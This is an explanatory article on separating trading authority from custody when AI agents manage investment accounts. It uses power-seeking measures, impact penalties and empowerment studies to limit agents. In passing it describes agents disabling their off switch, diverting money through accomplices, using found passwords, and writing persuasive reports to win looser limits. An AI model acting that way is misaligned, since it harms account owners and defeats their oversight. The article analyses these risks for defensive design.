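These experiments used small markets in which each agent could noticeably affect prices. An agent trading $1 million of large American shares is too small to do this, so it gains nothing by trading less aggressively. The findings matter more for thinly traded shares, and for large firms whose algorithms do much of the trading in a market. If agents collude, a broker may see only one agent's orders. An exchange sees everyone's orders, but must still distinguish collusion from traders who are each cautious for their own reasons.

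### Many agents selling at once

Agents can also move prices together simply because they run on the same model and read the same news. Suppose 10,000 owners each have a $1 million account run by a copy of the same agent, and each account holds $100,000 of the same company's shares. If bad news leads every agent to sell, and each places one $20,000 order a minute, they would try to sell $1 billion of shares in about five minutes, with every account inside its own limits. If $2 billion of the company's shares normally trade in a day, the price would probably fall sharply.

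Retail agents are still far below that scale. All the agent accounts Robinhood reported in July 2026 together held about a tenth of that $1 billion.

International bodies have nevertheless warned that AI could make firms' behaviour more correlated and leave many of them dependent on the same suppliers. Gong cites such warnings from the OECD, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Gong argues that the danger depends more on how many firms share the same models, and how directly the models' decisions become trades, than on how intelligent the models are. This is plausible, but it comes from a theoretical model that Gong hasn't fully tested against market data.

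The experimental evidence is mixed. Ren and colleagues report that in experiments by the US Federal Reserve, AI agents followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that agents in simulated markets usually kept prices near the asset's underlying value, whereas people tend to create bubbles in this type of experiment. But the agents finished with more similar portfolio values than people did. In another study, models largely copied the analyst rating in a report, even when the rating was fake.

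These results are compatible. Agents that ignore each other may still sell at the same time because they reason alike or because they all read the same rating.

An owner can reduce the damage by keeping each position small compared with the share's daily trading volume, so that the agent could still sell if others were selling too. This doesn't protect the wider market. Regulators would need to know which model was behind each order across many firms to see a crowded position forming. None of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed recorded coordination between firms in a live market.

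### Records the agent can't change

After a suspicious trade, the owner has to find out whether the agent made a mistake, acted on a fake story or used information it shouldn't have. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, a false headline about an upgrade for the chipmaker Nvidia enters an agent's news feed, and the agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys 2,000 shares two days later and 1,000 more two days after that. When a loss prompts a review, the agent reports that it holds 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800.

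To work out what happened, a reviewer needs the headline, its arrival time, and a log of when the agent stored and reused the belief, because the agent's explanation alone isn't enough. Ren and colleagues list five things needed to reconstruct a decision: the time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the purpose of each order, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. None of the studies they reviewed recorded all five.

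Asking the agent to make the decision again is a poor substitute. In one test with more than 4,700 reruns, the most advanced models were only 50 to 96 percent consistent on identical inputs. Regulation hasn't filled the gap either. When American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on managing financial model risk in April 2026, they left out generative and agentic AI.

The owner should therefore save the agent's inputs and messages somewhere the agent can't edit them, and check the trades it reports against the broker's records. These steps make it easier to find the cause and any other trades based on the same false story, but they won't recover the $50,000 from the thief. Many Japanese brokers compensated customers whose accounts had been hijacked, although the rules didn't strictly require it. Those customers hadn't authorised the trades, so an owner who connected the agent and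 gave it permission to trade would have a weaker claim.

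## Investment tasks that need more than placing orders

An agent that just buys and sells listed shares needs only trading authority. Professional investors also post collateral, sign contracts with banks, buy stakes in private companies, pay out clients who leave and vote at shareholder meetings. If an agent needed the owner's full authority for these tasks, separating trading from custody would suit only a narrow kind of investing.

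An agent usually doesn't need authority beyond placing orders, because a person or a custodian can hold the extra authority. But this can cause delays, and for some tasks the delays cost money.

### A margin call at three in the morning

A margin call is a broker's demand for more collateral, which is money or securities that protect the broker if the customer's positions lose value. The cash account in the running example isn't subject to margin calls, so suppose the owner instead lets the agent trade share index futures. The agent buys contracts covering $1 million of shares, and the broker requires collateral worth 10 percent of the contracts' value. The owner keeps $120,000 at the broker and the other $880,000 in a reserve account at a bank, where it earns more interest.

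The index falls 5 percent overnight. The contracts lose $50,000, which leaves $70,000 at the broker. The broker now requires $95,000, so at 3 a.m., while the owner is asleep, it asks for another $25,000 within the hour. The agent has taken no more market risk than if it had bought $1 million of shares outright. The owner has plenty of money, but it is in a different account.

If the agent could transfer money out of the reserve account, it could pay the $25,000 at once, provided the bank sends payments at that hour. But anyone who hijacked the agent could take the whole $880,000.

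A narrower permission would let the agent send money only to the owner's account at the futures broker. The SEC's *Staff Responses to Questions About the Custody Rule* (2020) says that the client's written authorisation for transfers between custodians should give the names and numbers of both accounts, so that the sending custodian can see that both belong to the client. Charles Schwab's *SEC Custody Rule*, a guide for advisers, calls these first-party transfers.

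A thief couldn't use this permission to withdraw money, but a faulty agent could move the entire reserve into the trading account and lose it there. The bank needs to cap transfers, at $50,000 a week for example. The futures broker should also limit the agent to $1 million of contracts regardless of the account balance, so that the agent can't use transfers meant to support its existing position to build a bigger one. An owner may have trouble finding a bank that offers such a precise permission.

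Holding spare cash at the broker avoids the transfer. With $280,000 there instead of $120,000, the account would have just enough to absorb a 20 percent fall in the index without a margin call. If cash earns two percentage points less at the broker than at the bank, the extra $160,000 costs the owner $3,200 a year. That balance would be too small if the broker raised its collateral requirement, as brokers often do in volatile markets.

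The owner could also do nothing and let the broker sell. The remaining $70,000 is enough collateral for $700,000 of contracts, so the broker would have to sell $250,000 of them. If the thin overnight market makes the price 0.5 percent worse, the sale costs the owner $1,250. The owner would also miss a gain of about $13,000 if the index recovered the next day, but would avoid a loss of $12,500 if it fell another 5 percent. At an expected return of 5 percent a year above cash, keeping $250,000 invested for one more day is worth about $50 on average.

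Brokers may sell more than they need to, or at a bad moment. The agent can avoid this by using its trading authority to sell the $250,000 of assets itself before the deadline.

| Response to the margin call | Cost to the owner | What a hijacker of the agent could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent may transfer money anywhere | Almost nothing | $880,000, which a thief could withdraw |
| Agent may send $50,000 a week to the futures account | Almost nothing, if the payment arrives in time | Another $50,000 a week, through bad trades only |
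| Owner keeps $280,000 at the broker | About $3,200 a year | Another $160,000, through bad trades only |
| Agent or broker sells contracts | About $1,300 for this call | Nothing extra |

On these figures, selling is cheaper than holding the spare cash unless such calls come at least three times a year. Full transfer rights would save the owner a small sum but put most of the $1 million at risk of theft.

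Selling a position to meet a demand for collateral is a worse option when the position is a hedge. In September 2022, many British pension funds held derivatives that offset changes in the cost of their future pensions. When government bond prices plunged, these derivatives lost money and the funds had to post collateral within days or hours. Many funds had enough assets, but trustees of smaller funds couldn't always approve and deliver the money in time. Funds sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further, until the Bank of England stepped in and bought £19.3 billion of bonds.

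This is good evidence that slow approvals can be expensive. Regulators responded by telling the funds to hold much more collateral in reserve and telling trustees to arrange in advance how they would top it up. The owner of an AI-traded account can do both without giving the manager a general right to withdraw money.

### Signing contracts with banks

Futures have standard terms, so once a person has opened the account, buying them takes only an ordinary order. A swap is a private contract, usually with a bank, to exchange one set of payments for another. For example, the bank might pay the owner the return on a share index in exchange for interest. The contract can last for years and sets out when the bank may demand collateral or end the deal early. If the owner signs it personally, the bank may be able to claim unpaid losses from the other $9 million.

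The owner therefore has good reason to keep the agent from signing the contract, but can still let it make individual trades. Banks and their clients usually negotiate one master agreement and then add a short confirmation for each swap. The owner and a lawyer can negotiate the master agreement, and the bank can accept only certain types of swap from the agent, within set limits on size and length. The negotiation may take weeks, but it happens only once for each bank. The owner could also set up a company that holds only the agent's $1 million and have the company sign the agreement, although the bank may then ask for a personal guarantee.

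A custodian can handle the collateral for a swap. If an adviser has custody of a client's assets and posts some of them as collateral, the SEC's staff require the collateral to stay with a qualified custodian. The agent can still check the bank's calculations and tell the owner if a demand for collateral looks wrong.

Lending shares requires even less of the agent. Short sellers pay a fee to borrow shares, and many brokers and custodians run lending programmes that a customer can join with one signature. If the fee were 0.1 percent a year, lending $500,000 of shares for a year would earn $500. The owner normally cannot vote the shares while they are on loan.

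### Private companies, loans and property

Advisers commonly trade assets that don't settle by delivery versus payment, such as bank loans and stakes in private funds (Sidley, *US Securities and Exchange Commission Issues Two New Frequently Asked Questions*, 2018). Sidley, a law firm, worried that the SEC's guidance might treat every such trade as a sign of custody.

An agent can find a private company, read its accounts, compare the share price with similar deals and recommend investing $200,000. Someone then has to sign the purchase agreement and send the money, perhaps before the shares arrive. A criminal may email false bank details at this stage, so a person should confirm the details by calling a number they already have. Most private deals take weeks, so waiting until morning to make that call rarely matters.

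For property, a lawyer or escrow company can hold the buyer's money until the seller hands over the deed, which works much like delivery versus payment. An owner has to arrange this protection, because the custody rule doesn't apply to buildings. Katten's *SEC Proposes Amendments to the Custody Rule* notes that the rule also exempts advisers from keeping some privately offered securities at a qualified custodian.

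Some private investments require repeated payments. An investor who commits $200,000 to a private equity fund usually pays in instalments over several years, as the fund requests them. In 2017, the SEC's staff described a permission that suits such payments. They set conditions under which an adviser could send a client's money to an outside party without an annual surprise examination. The National Law Review lists these conditions.

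The client names the recipient in a signed instruction to the custodian and authorises the adviser to direct payments to that recipient. The adviser can't change the recipient or its account details, and has to keep records showing that the recipient isn't a related party. The custodian verifies the instruction, notifies the client after each payment and confirms the arrangement every year, and the client can cancel it.

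An agent with this permission could pay the fund on time but couldn't redirect the money to a thief. The conditions don't limit the amount, though, so the owner should add a total cap of $200,000. The staff still classed the arrangement as custody, because the adviser could use the client's money "for any purpose other than authorized trading".

### Opening accounts and paying out investors

An agent might find that another broker charges less. If switching would save 0.02 percent on $20 million of trades a year, the owner would gain $4,000 a year. A week's delay in opening the new account would cost about $77, so there is little reason to let the agent open it.

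There is also a strong reason not to let an agent open accounts. Whoever opens an account chooses its settings, so the agent could give the account margin borrowing, withdrawals and no limit on order size. The SEC's staff saw a similar danger with human advisers. They accept that an adviser who can only have money sent to the client's own address doesn't have custody, but not if the adviser can also open accounts for the client or, as a rule, change the client's address.

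Sometimes a task needs only trading rights but the available login gives more. For example, an adviser may use a client's password to rebalance a pension account. The SEC's staff consider this custody if the password also lets the adviser withdraw money or transfer it to someone else's account. An owner should give an agent such a task only if the pension provider offers a login without those powers.

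If the agent trades for a fund with several investors, someone also has to handle deposits and investors' requests for their money back, called redemptions. Funds commonly hire an administrator to keep the list of investors and value their shares. When an investor asks to redeem $100,000, the administrator can check the request and the custodian can pay the investor's registered bank account. The agent only needs to know how much cash to raise and by when.

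The agent shouldn't value the fund. Suppose ten investors own equal shares of a fund worth $900,000, but the agent values it at $1 million. An investor who leaves receives $100,000 instead of $90,000, and the other nine together lose $10,000. Many hedge funds require weeks of notice for a redemption, so an independent valuation doesn't have to delay the payment.

### Voting the shares

Shareholders elect a company's directors and vote on matters such as mergers and executive pay. With enough votes, they can replace the people who run the company. Voting takes no money out of the account and places no order, so a ban on withdrawals and limits on orders don't prevent it.

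The agent with $1 million has very few votes. If it owns $100,000 of shares in a company worth $100 billion, it controls one vote in a million. An AI system gains much more influence if it votes on behalf of thousands of accounts or advises the people who do.

Many large investors pay a proxy adviser to research each shareholder vote and recommend how to cast it. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, had about 97 percent of this market by 2024, according to Banking Dive. Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees investment managers, complained in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026) that proxy advisers can influence companies "without having to buy a single share of stock". An AI system that recommends votes could also influence companies without owning their stock.

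In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm said it would stop using proxy advisers for votes at American companies and switch to Proxy IQ, an in-house AI tool. Banking Dive reports that the tool analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. JPMorgan planned to offer it on an investment platform that held over $3 trillion at the end of 2024, although only part of that would be in American shares.

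According to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), Proxy IQ gives its recommendations to portfolio managers. This makes it closer to an AI that drafts orders than to one that sends them. But if each meeting had ten items, the managers would face more than 30,000 decisions a year and could study only a few closely.

In *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Daly described the same weakness in the use of proxy advisers. Many investment managers follow the adviser's recommendation by default, and he observed that overriding any default takes effort. If a recommendation takes effect unless someone objects, whoever makes it has most of the power to decide. Knowing how often JPMorgan's managers overrule Proxy IQ would help, though a low figure could mean either that they have good reason to trust its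 advice or that they don't check it.

Daly sees AI as a "compelling opportunity" for managers with many votes to cast, but he said AI that can carry out its own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). ESG Dive reports that he also wants firms to oversee what their voting agents produce and to make their use of AI transparent, auditable and consistent. These are one official's views, not SEC rules.

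The owner of a small account can leave voting out of the agent's mandate. American advisers don't have to vote every client's shares and can agree with the client on what voting they will do, according to Dechert's *SEC IM Director Shares Views on Proxy Voting*. *Investment Advisers* (2026) reports that Daly cited quantitative and systematic managers as an example of investors for whom not voting may make sense. An agent that plans to sell its shares within a week also has little reason to vote on the company's next board.

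But if many AI-traded accounts abstained, other shareholders would gain influence. If holders of 20 percent of a company's shares didn't vote, someone with 10 percent would cast 12.5 percent of the votes.

An owner who wants to vote can choose a voting policy without managing the investments. Since 2023, Vanguard has let investors in some of its funds choose a policy for voting their portion of the fund's shares. Vanguard (2026) reports that more than half a million investors take part and that the choice covers funds with about $4 trillion in assets. An owner could similarly write a policy and let software apply it to routine votes, but a person would still need to decide unusual ones, such as whether to accept a takeover.

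The list of shares an agent may trade matters more if the agent can also vote. A company normally sets a record date, and whoever owns shares on that date may vote. An agent could therefore buy shares just before the record date, sell them soon afterwards and still vote. With $100,000, it could briefly hold 5 percent of a company worth $2 million. If the list includes only large companies, the same money would buy a far smaller percentage.

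### Negotiating with management

Some investors make money by changing how a company is run. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm with about 0.02 percent of the oil company ExxonMobil, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board by persuading much larger shareholders to vote for its candidates. A limit on position size would therefore not have restricted the firm's influence.

An AI agent could help with such a campaign by studying the company and drafting letters. The owner can require a person to sign the letters and attend the meetings, but this achieves little if that person repeats whatever the agent wrote. The work consists of deciding what to demand, what to concede and whom to persuade, so people have to make those decisions themselves to keep control of it.

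Talks with management can also produce inside information, so the agent that trades should not attend the meetings or read the notes.

People should also settle the terms when the owner buys a whole private company or signs a master agreement with a bank, because those terms determine who controls the business or how much the owner might owe. An agent can still do much of the analysis. The table sorts the tasks by the authority the agent needs.

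| Group | Task | What the agent gets | Cost of leaving the rest to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading rights only | Trading listed shares, futures and options | Trading rights | None once the account is open |
| Trading rights only | Raising cash for a margin call or a redemption | Trading rights | None |
| Narrow extra right | Topping up collateral | Capped transfers to one named account | A forced sale if the cap is too low |
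| Narrow extra right | Trading swaps | Swaps of a set type, size and length | Weeks of negotiation, once for each bank |
| Narrow extra right | Paying a private fund's instalments | Capped payments to one named recipient | Very little |
| Narrow extra right | Routine share votes | Permission to apply the owner's policy | Time to write the policy |
| Negotiation or control | Opening accounts | No authority | A few days |
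| Negotiation or control | Buying private companies or property | No authority beyond advising | Sometimes a lost deal |
| Negotiation or control | Contested votes and talks with management | No authority beyond advising | Much of a person's time |

### The case for wider authority

Many markets move when people are asleep or their banks are closed, and crypto markets never close. On 10 and 11 October 2025, a Friday and a Saturday, crypto exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours. An agent that could move money freely might have saved some of its owner's positions, while one that had to wait for approval would have lost them. An agent might also find a private loan at a good price from a seller who wants an answer in ten minutes. If other investors let their agents accept immediately, an owner who insists on approving each deal will keep losing the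 best ones.

People are not always a good safeguard either. Someone woken at 3 a.m. by an urgent request may approve a fraudulent payment that a well-designed agent would have questioned.

These are good reasons to automate payments, but a custodian can automate a capped payment to a named account without giving the agent any wider authority. Quick transfers aren't always helpful in a crash either, because the agent might keep sending money to a losing position until none is left.

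The savings also have to justify the risk. In the margin example, giving the agent unrestricted access to the reserve would save the owner the $3,200 annual cost of holding spare cash but expose $880,000 to theft. If a successful hijacking emptied the reserve, the access would be worthwhile only if the chance of one were below about 0.4 percent a year. No record of AI agents holding such authority is long enough to support so low an estimate.

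Fast private deals are harder to pre-authorise because the agent doesn't know the seller in advance. The owner could instead give the agent full control of a small account, perhaps $50,000, to buy contracts that can lose no more than their purchase price. The owner could then lose all $50,000 to theft or a bad deal. If quick decisions added 4 percentage points to the account's annual return, the owner would gain $2,000 a year, so theft of the full account would wipe out 25 years of that gain.

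Having someone on duty every hour of the year takes about five full-time staff, who might cost $750,000 a year. A firm managing $10 billion can afford this, because it is less than 0.01 percent of its assets. The same staff would cost three-quarters of the agent's $1 million account, so the account's owner would do better to avoid strategies that need a person available overnight.

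## Measuring the power that the arrangement leaves the agent

An agent without withdrawal rights still has some power, and a formula helps to compare it with the power of an agent that holds the money. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, provide one. They consider many possible goals, work out the best result an agent could get for each one from its current situation, and take the average:

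Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here, s is the agent's current situation, and each goal assigns a score to every situation the agent could be in. V(s) is the highest total score the agent could collect from s onwards. R(s) is the score for s itself, which is subtracted because the agent can't change its current situation. The number γ, slightly below 1, makes later scores count for less, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average score per step.

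If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a dead end gets 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two places and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, and with three places to choose from, its power is 3/4.

The result depends on which goals go into the average. If every goal rewarded being switched off, a switched-off agent would count as having the most power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its final goals. Money is an easier case, because an agent with $2 million can buy anything an agent with $1 million can.

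### A penalty for gaining or losing abilities

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty called attainable utility preservation. The designers choose a set of goals besides the agent's task. For each of these goals, the agent compares how well it could do after an action with how well it could do after doing nothing. The penalty adds up the differences:

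Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ is the best result the agent could attain for goal i after taking action a in situation s. The agent maximises its reward for the task minus λ × penalty ÷ scale, where λ sets how severe the penalty is. The usual scale is the sum of the results the agent could attain after doing nothing.

The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as much as losses. Counting losses discourages the agent from breaking things, and counting gains discourages it from disabling its off switch, because doing so would make it better able to achieve almost any goal.

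The researchers tested the penalty in small grid worlds. In one, an agent could reach its target by pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner or by walking a slightly longer route around it. Five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent avoid the damage and still reach the target. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later used the method in much larger environments with a single random goal.

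Comparing an action with inaction only one step ahead can miss most of the action's effect. In an example from *Conservative Agency*, an agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. Disabling it at the first step brings a penalty of only 1, because the agent could still disable it at the next step if it first did nothing. If the comparison were with being shut down, the penalty would be about 250 at the discount the researchers used. Profits also accumulate over many steps, so a useful test of a trading agent compares a year of trading with a year of doing nothing.

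### Doubling $1 million with and without custody

Suppose the agent doubles the $1 million account in a year. One measure of the agent's power is the number of dollars it could spend on each of three outside goals: buying computing power, paying an accomplice, and funding a new account that it controls. The calculation counts the same dollar three times because it considers each goal separately.

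An agent with custody could spend $1 million on any of these goals at the start and $2 million after the profit. Its power doubles, and the penalty is three times $1 million, or $3 million. Dividing by the usual scale, which is also $3 million, gives 1.

If the task reward is the account's percentage gain, g, the agent's score is g − λg, or (1 − λ)g. At λ = 0.67, the default in the grid-world tests, the agent keeps a third of its reward for making money. At λ = 1 it has no reason to trade, and above 1 it does best by doing nothing. So the objection that penalizing power also penalizes useful work is correct for an agent that holds the money. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes the same link in companies run by AI agents, where an agent's resources grow if it does well.

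An agent with trading rights alone can't spend money directly on the three goals. It could only overpay an accomplice for shares and rely on the accomplice to pass the money on. The table shows how much it could divert under different limits.

| What the agent may do | Power at the start | Power after doubling the account | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw money | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
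| Buy any listed share, up to $100,000 in each company | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Buy heavily traded shares until it has lost 2 percent of the account | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Buy heavily traded shares until it has lost $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

In the second row, the agent fills the account with shares whose prices an accomplice has pushed to twice their fair value. The last two rows assume that only a person can restart the agent after it reaches its loss limit. The figures in those two rows are deliberately high, since an accomplice would struggle to capture the losses on heavily traded shares.

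With fixed dollar limits, profit doesn't affect the penalty. The agent can earn any amount for the owner without becoming better able to pursue the outside goals. With loose limits, trading rights leave the agent half as much power as custody would, and profit brings half the penalty that it would under custody.

The choice of scale can hide this difference. In the third row, dividing the $60,000 penalty by the agent's starting total of $60,000 gives 1, the same as for the agent with custody. To compare arrangements, an owner should divide every penalty by the same amount. Dividing by $3 million gives 1, 0.5, 0.02 and 0 for the four rows.

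Choosing λ is also difficult. Overman and Bayati (2026) point out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original method has no principled way to do it. Their successor method adjusts the severity during use, based on how often something goes wrong, and replaces the calculated values with scores from separate overseers.

The zero in the last row also depends on the choice of goals, because all three need money outside the account. If one of the goals were to push up the price of a small company's shares, the agent could pursue it by trading within the account, and doubling the account might double its power to do so. An owner can reduce this power with position limits, a list of permitted shares and a ceiling on the agent's capital.

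### Does choosing trades require more power?

The argument that portfolio management doesn't require an agent to gain power has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent's task is to choose trades.
2. Other people and firms can move the assets and set the limits.
3. Withholding those powers from the agent costs little.
4. Therefore, the task does not require the agent to gain power.

Whether the first premise holds depends on how the owner words the task. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of AI agents that run computer systems, defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the assigned task needs. A request for another $4 million arguably serves the task if the owner asked the agent to make as much money as possible, but it clearly goes beyond the task if the owner asked the agent to invest a specified account in specified shares.

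The second premise is true for listed shares at an ordinary broker, but only if the agent can't reach a login with wider rights. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured how much power an agent gains by logging in. They used empowerment, a measure of how strongly an agent's actions influence what happens later. Their agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could manage an online shop. One version of GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Its estimated empowerment rose sharply when it typed valid details, averaging 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.)

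An agent that found the owner's brokerage password would show a similar jump in empowerment. A monitor based on empowerment might detect this, though it could also raise false alarms. In another test, the model Qwen scored highly partly because it went to outside websites while failing its tasks.

Withholding the extra powers barely hinders someone who trades listed shares, but it can seriously hinder someone who negotiates with company managers or has to accept private deals within minutes. The third premise therefore supports the argument for much of investing, but not all of it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) makes a compatible economic argument that the value of financial agents comes from widening the set of actions people can safely delegate, not from giving agents as much autonomy as possible.

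The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but it is about what the task requires, not what the agent will try to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that extra options can't lower the best result an agent could get, as long as the old ones stay available on the same terms. An agent that cares only about profit therefore loses nothing by accepting free withdrawal rights, and it might find a use for them.

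Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open. Their theorem describes optimal agents, and real agents are not optimal. Tarsney thinks the idea that agents tend to keep options open contains some truth but may predict little about a particular agent. An owner doesn't need to settle this dispute if the custodian would refuse a withdrawal whatever the agent wants.

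### An agent the owner can't replace

An owner might keep every formal power and still be unable to use it in practice. After five years, perhaps only the agent understands the portfolio, so the owner is afraid to dismiss the agent.

In the running example, dependence on the agent is a fairly mild problem. The owner could sell all the shares and buy an index fund. If trading costs 0.05 percent, selling $1 million of shares costs $500, plus any tax on the gains. The owner would also lose any return the agent was earning above the market. Dependence is much more serious for a firm that has dismissed its human managers, or for an owner whose account holds complicated hedges.

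The penalty for the three outside goals would stay at zero, because being hard to replace doesn't by itself give the agent money to spend. The penalty would rise only if the agent could use the owner's dependence to get wider authority. The company that supplies the agent could benefit sooner. If it raised its yearly fee from 1 to 2 percent of the account, a dependent owner would pay another $10,000 a year, and a measure of the agent's power wouldn't show this.

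A measure of the owner's power would be more useful here. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes one based on the effective number of goals that people can attain. An earlier paper on the approach, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), suggests reducing people's dependence on an AI system by making it plan as if it had a small chance of starting to act at random, or even to minimise human power. The system would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

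That paper also warns that a system designed to increase human power might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused, so it doesn't provide a ready-made design for an investment agent. But the owner can apply the idea by asking what they could still do if the agent failed tomorrow. One way to find out is to switch the agent off for two weeks each year and have someone else run the account.

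### Looser limits after good results

An agent's success can also persuade its owner to loosen the limits. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) explains that people judge an AI to be more reliable after seeing it succeed, and that this trust affects how much they delegate. Such trust is reasonable when the successes are good evidence of reliability, but investment returns often aren't, since a losing strategy can look good for years.

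The best figures on how people loosen limits on agents come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 percent of permission requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

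Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and showed each one a clearly dangerous command during a session. Only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

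Experienced users let the agent work without approvals in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of steps compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have switched from checking each action to watching for problems, which works only if a person can step in before the damage is done.

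Suppose the owner of an investment account raises the $20,000 loss limit by half after each profitable year. After five such years the limit is about $152,000, and the agent could divert up to that amount to an accomplice. Anyone who recalculates the agent's power each year will see this increase.

Using the penalty to prevent the increase is harder. If the agent's forecast leaves out the owner's reaction to its profits, the penalty for making money stays at zero. If the forecast includes the reaction, the agent expects honest profits to lead to looser limits, and the penalty discourages it from making money, which was the original objection.

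The owner can avoid this by fixing the limits for several years at a time instead of tying them to profits. Permissions should also expire. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 44 incidents in which a permission outlasted the conditions under which the user gave it, and in 28 of them a more autonomous agent carried old access into new activities. In the coding figures, users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed but only 3 percent of its individual requests, so an owner may do better at reviewing a yearly change of limits than at approving hundreds of orders.

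An agent could also win looser limits by writing persuasive reports. Turner said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the penalty doesn't really help against manipulation, except by making an agent less inclined to manipulate people to gain power. Song and colleagues likewise note that empowerment leaves out indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. An owner should therefore get the evidence for any change in limits from the broker.

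### Competitors who drop the limits

A careful owner may face pressure from less careful ones. Turner described the limit on an AI system's impact as a knob that competing firms would each be tempted to turn up a little. Turner expected someone to turn it too far, and partly for this reason had become less hopeful about using the impact penalty for very powerful systems.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly predicts that AI systems will eventually make better and faster investment decisions than people, putting firms that insist on strict human oversight at a disadvantage.

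Suppose one fund restricts its agents and earns 8 percent a year, while another gives its agents full control and earns 9 percent. The second fund also has a 2 percent chance each year of losing everything to a theft or an error. Its average return is therefore only about 6.8 percent, but it has a 94 percent chance of getting through three years without such a loss. During that time it looks like the better fund and may take clients from the first.

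This objection gives firms a reason to grant the extra power, but it doesn't refute the premises, because the task still doesn't require that power. Calculating the penalty would reveal the second fund's choice, but the fund can set λ to zero or not use the penalty at all.

When a rule requires every firm to keep a safeguard, none can legally win customers by dropping it. The American market access rule did this for brokers' order checks. The same approach could work for custody, though firms might move to countries with looser rules.

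### Many small accounts

If AI agents traded $1 million for each of ten million owners, they would trade $10 trillion in total. Under strict limits, every agent's penalty for the three outside goals could be zero, which would make the total penalty zero too. Yet the agents' choices would still affect share prices across the economy, and therefore how cheaply each company could raise money.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for one version of this outcome, in which people stay rich or get richer while AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions. They argue that today's economy serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. If AI replaces much of that work and also decides where to invest, companies will have less reason to provide what people want. Making each AI system follow its designer's intentions wouldn't be enough to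 prevent this, because people could lose influence through many systems doing their jobs well.

Separating trading from custody only partly limits the agent's power. The owners still receive the profits, and they can withdraw their money or forbid investments they dislike. Index funds already invest trillions of dollars without anyone judging each company, and investors haven't lost control of their savings. But an index fund follows a published rule that people can debate and change. Nobody can write down the rule a large AI model uses to pick shares. Withdrawing also has little effect on the wider economy if the only practical alternative is another agent running the same model.

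The long-term prediction is speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That is a strong assumption if the same process also weakens the economies and governments that AI development depends on.

The formal measure could detect part of the problem if someone treated all copies of a model as one agent and added goals such as raising the price of a particular company's shares. With a limit of $100,000 per company in each account, 100,000 copies could put $10 billion into one company. Even if every owner keeps their limit fixed, the total grows with the number of accounts, which no owner controls.
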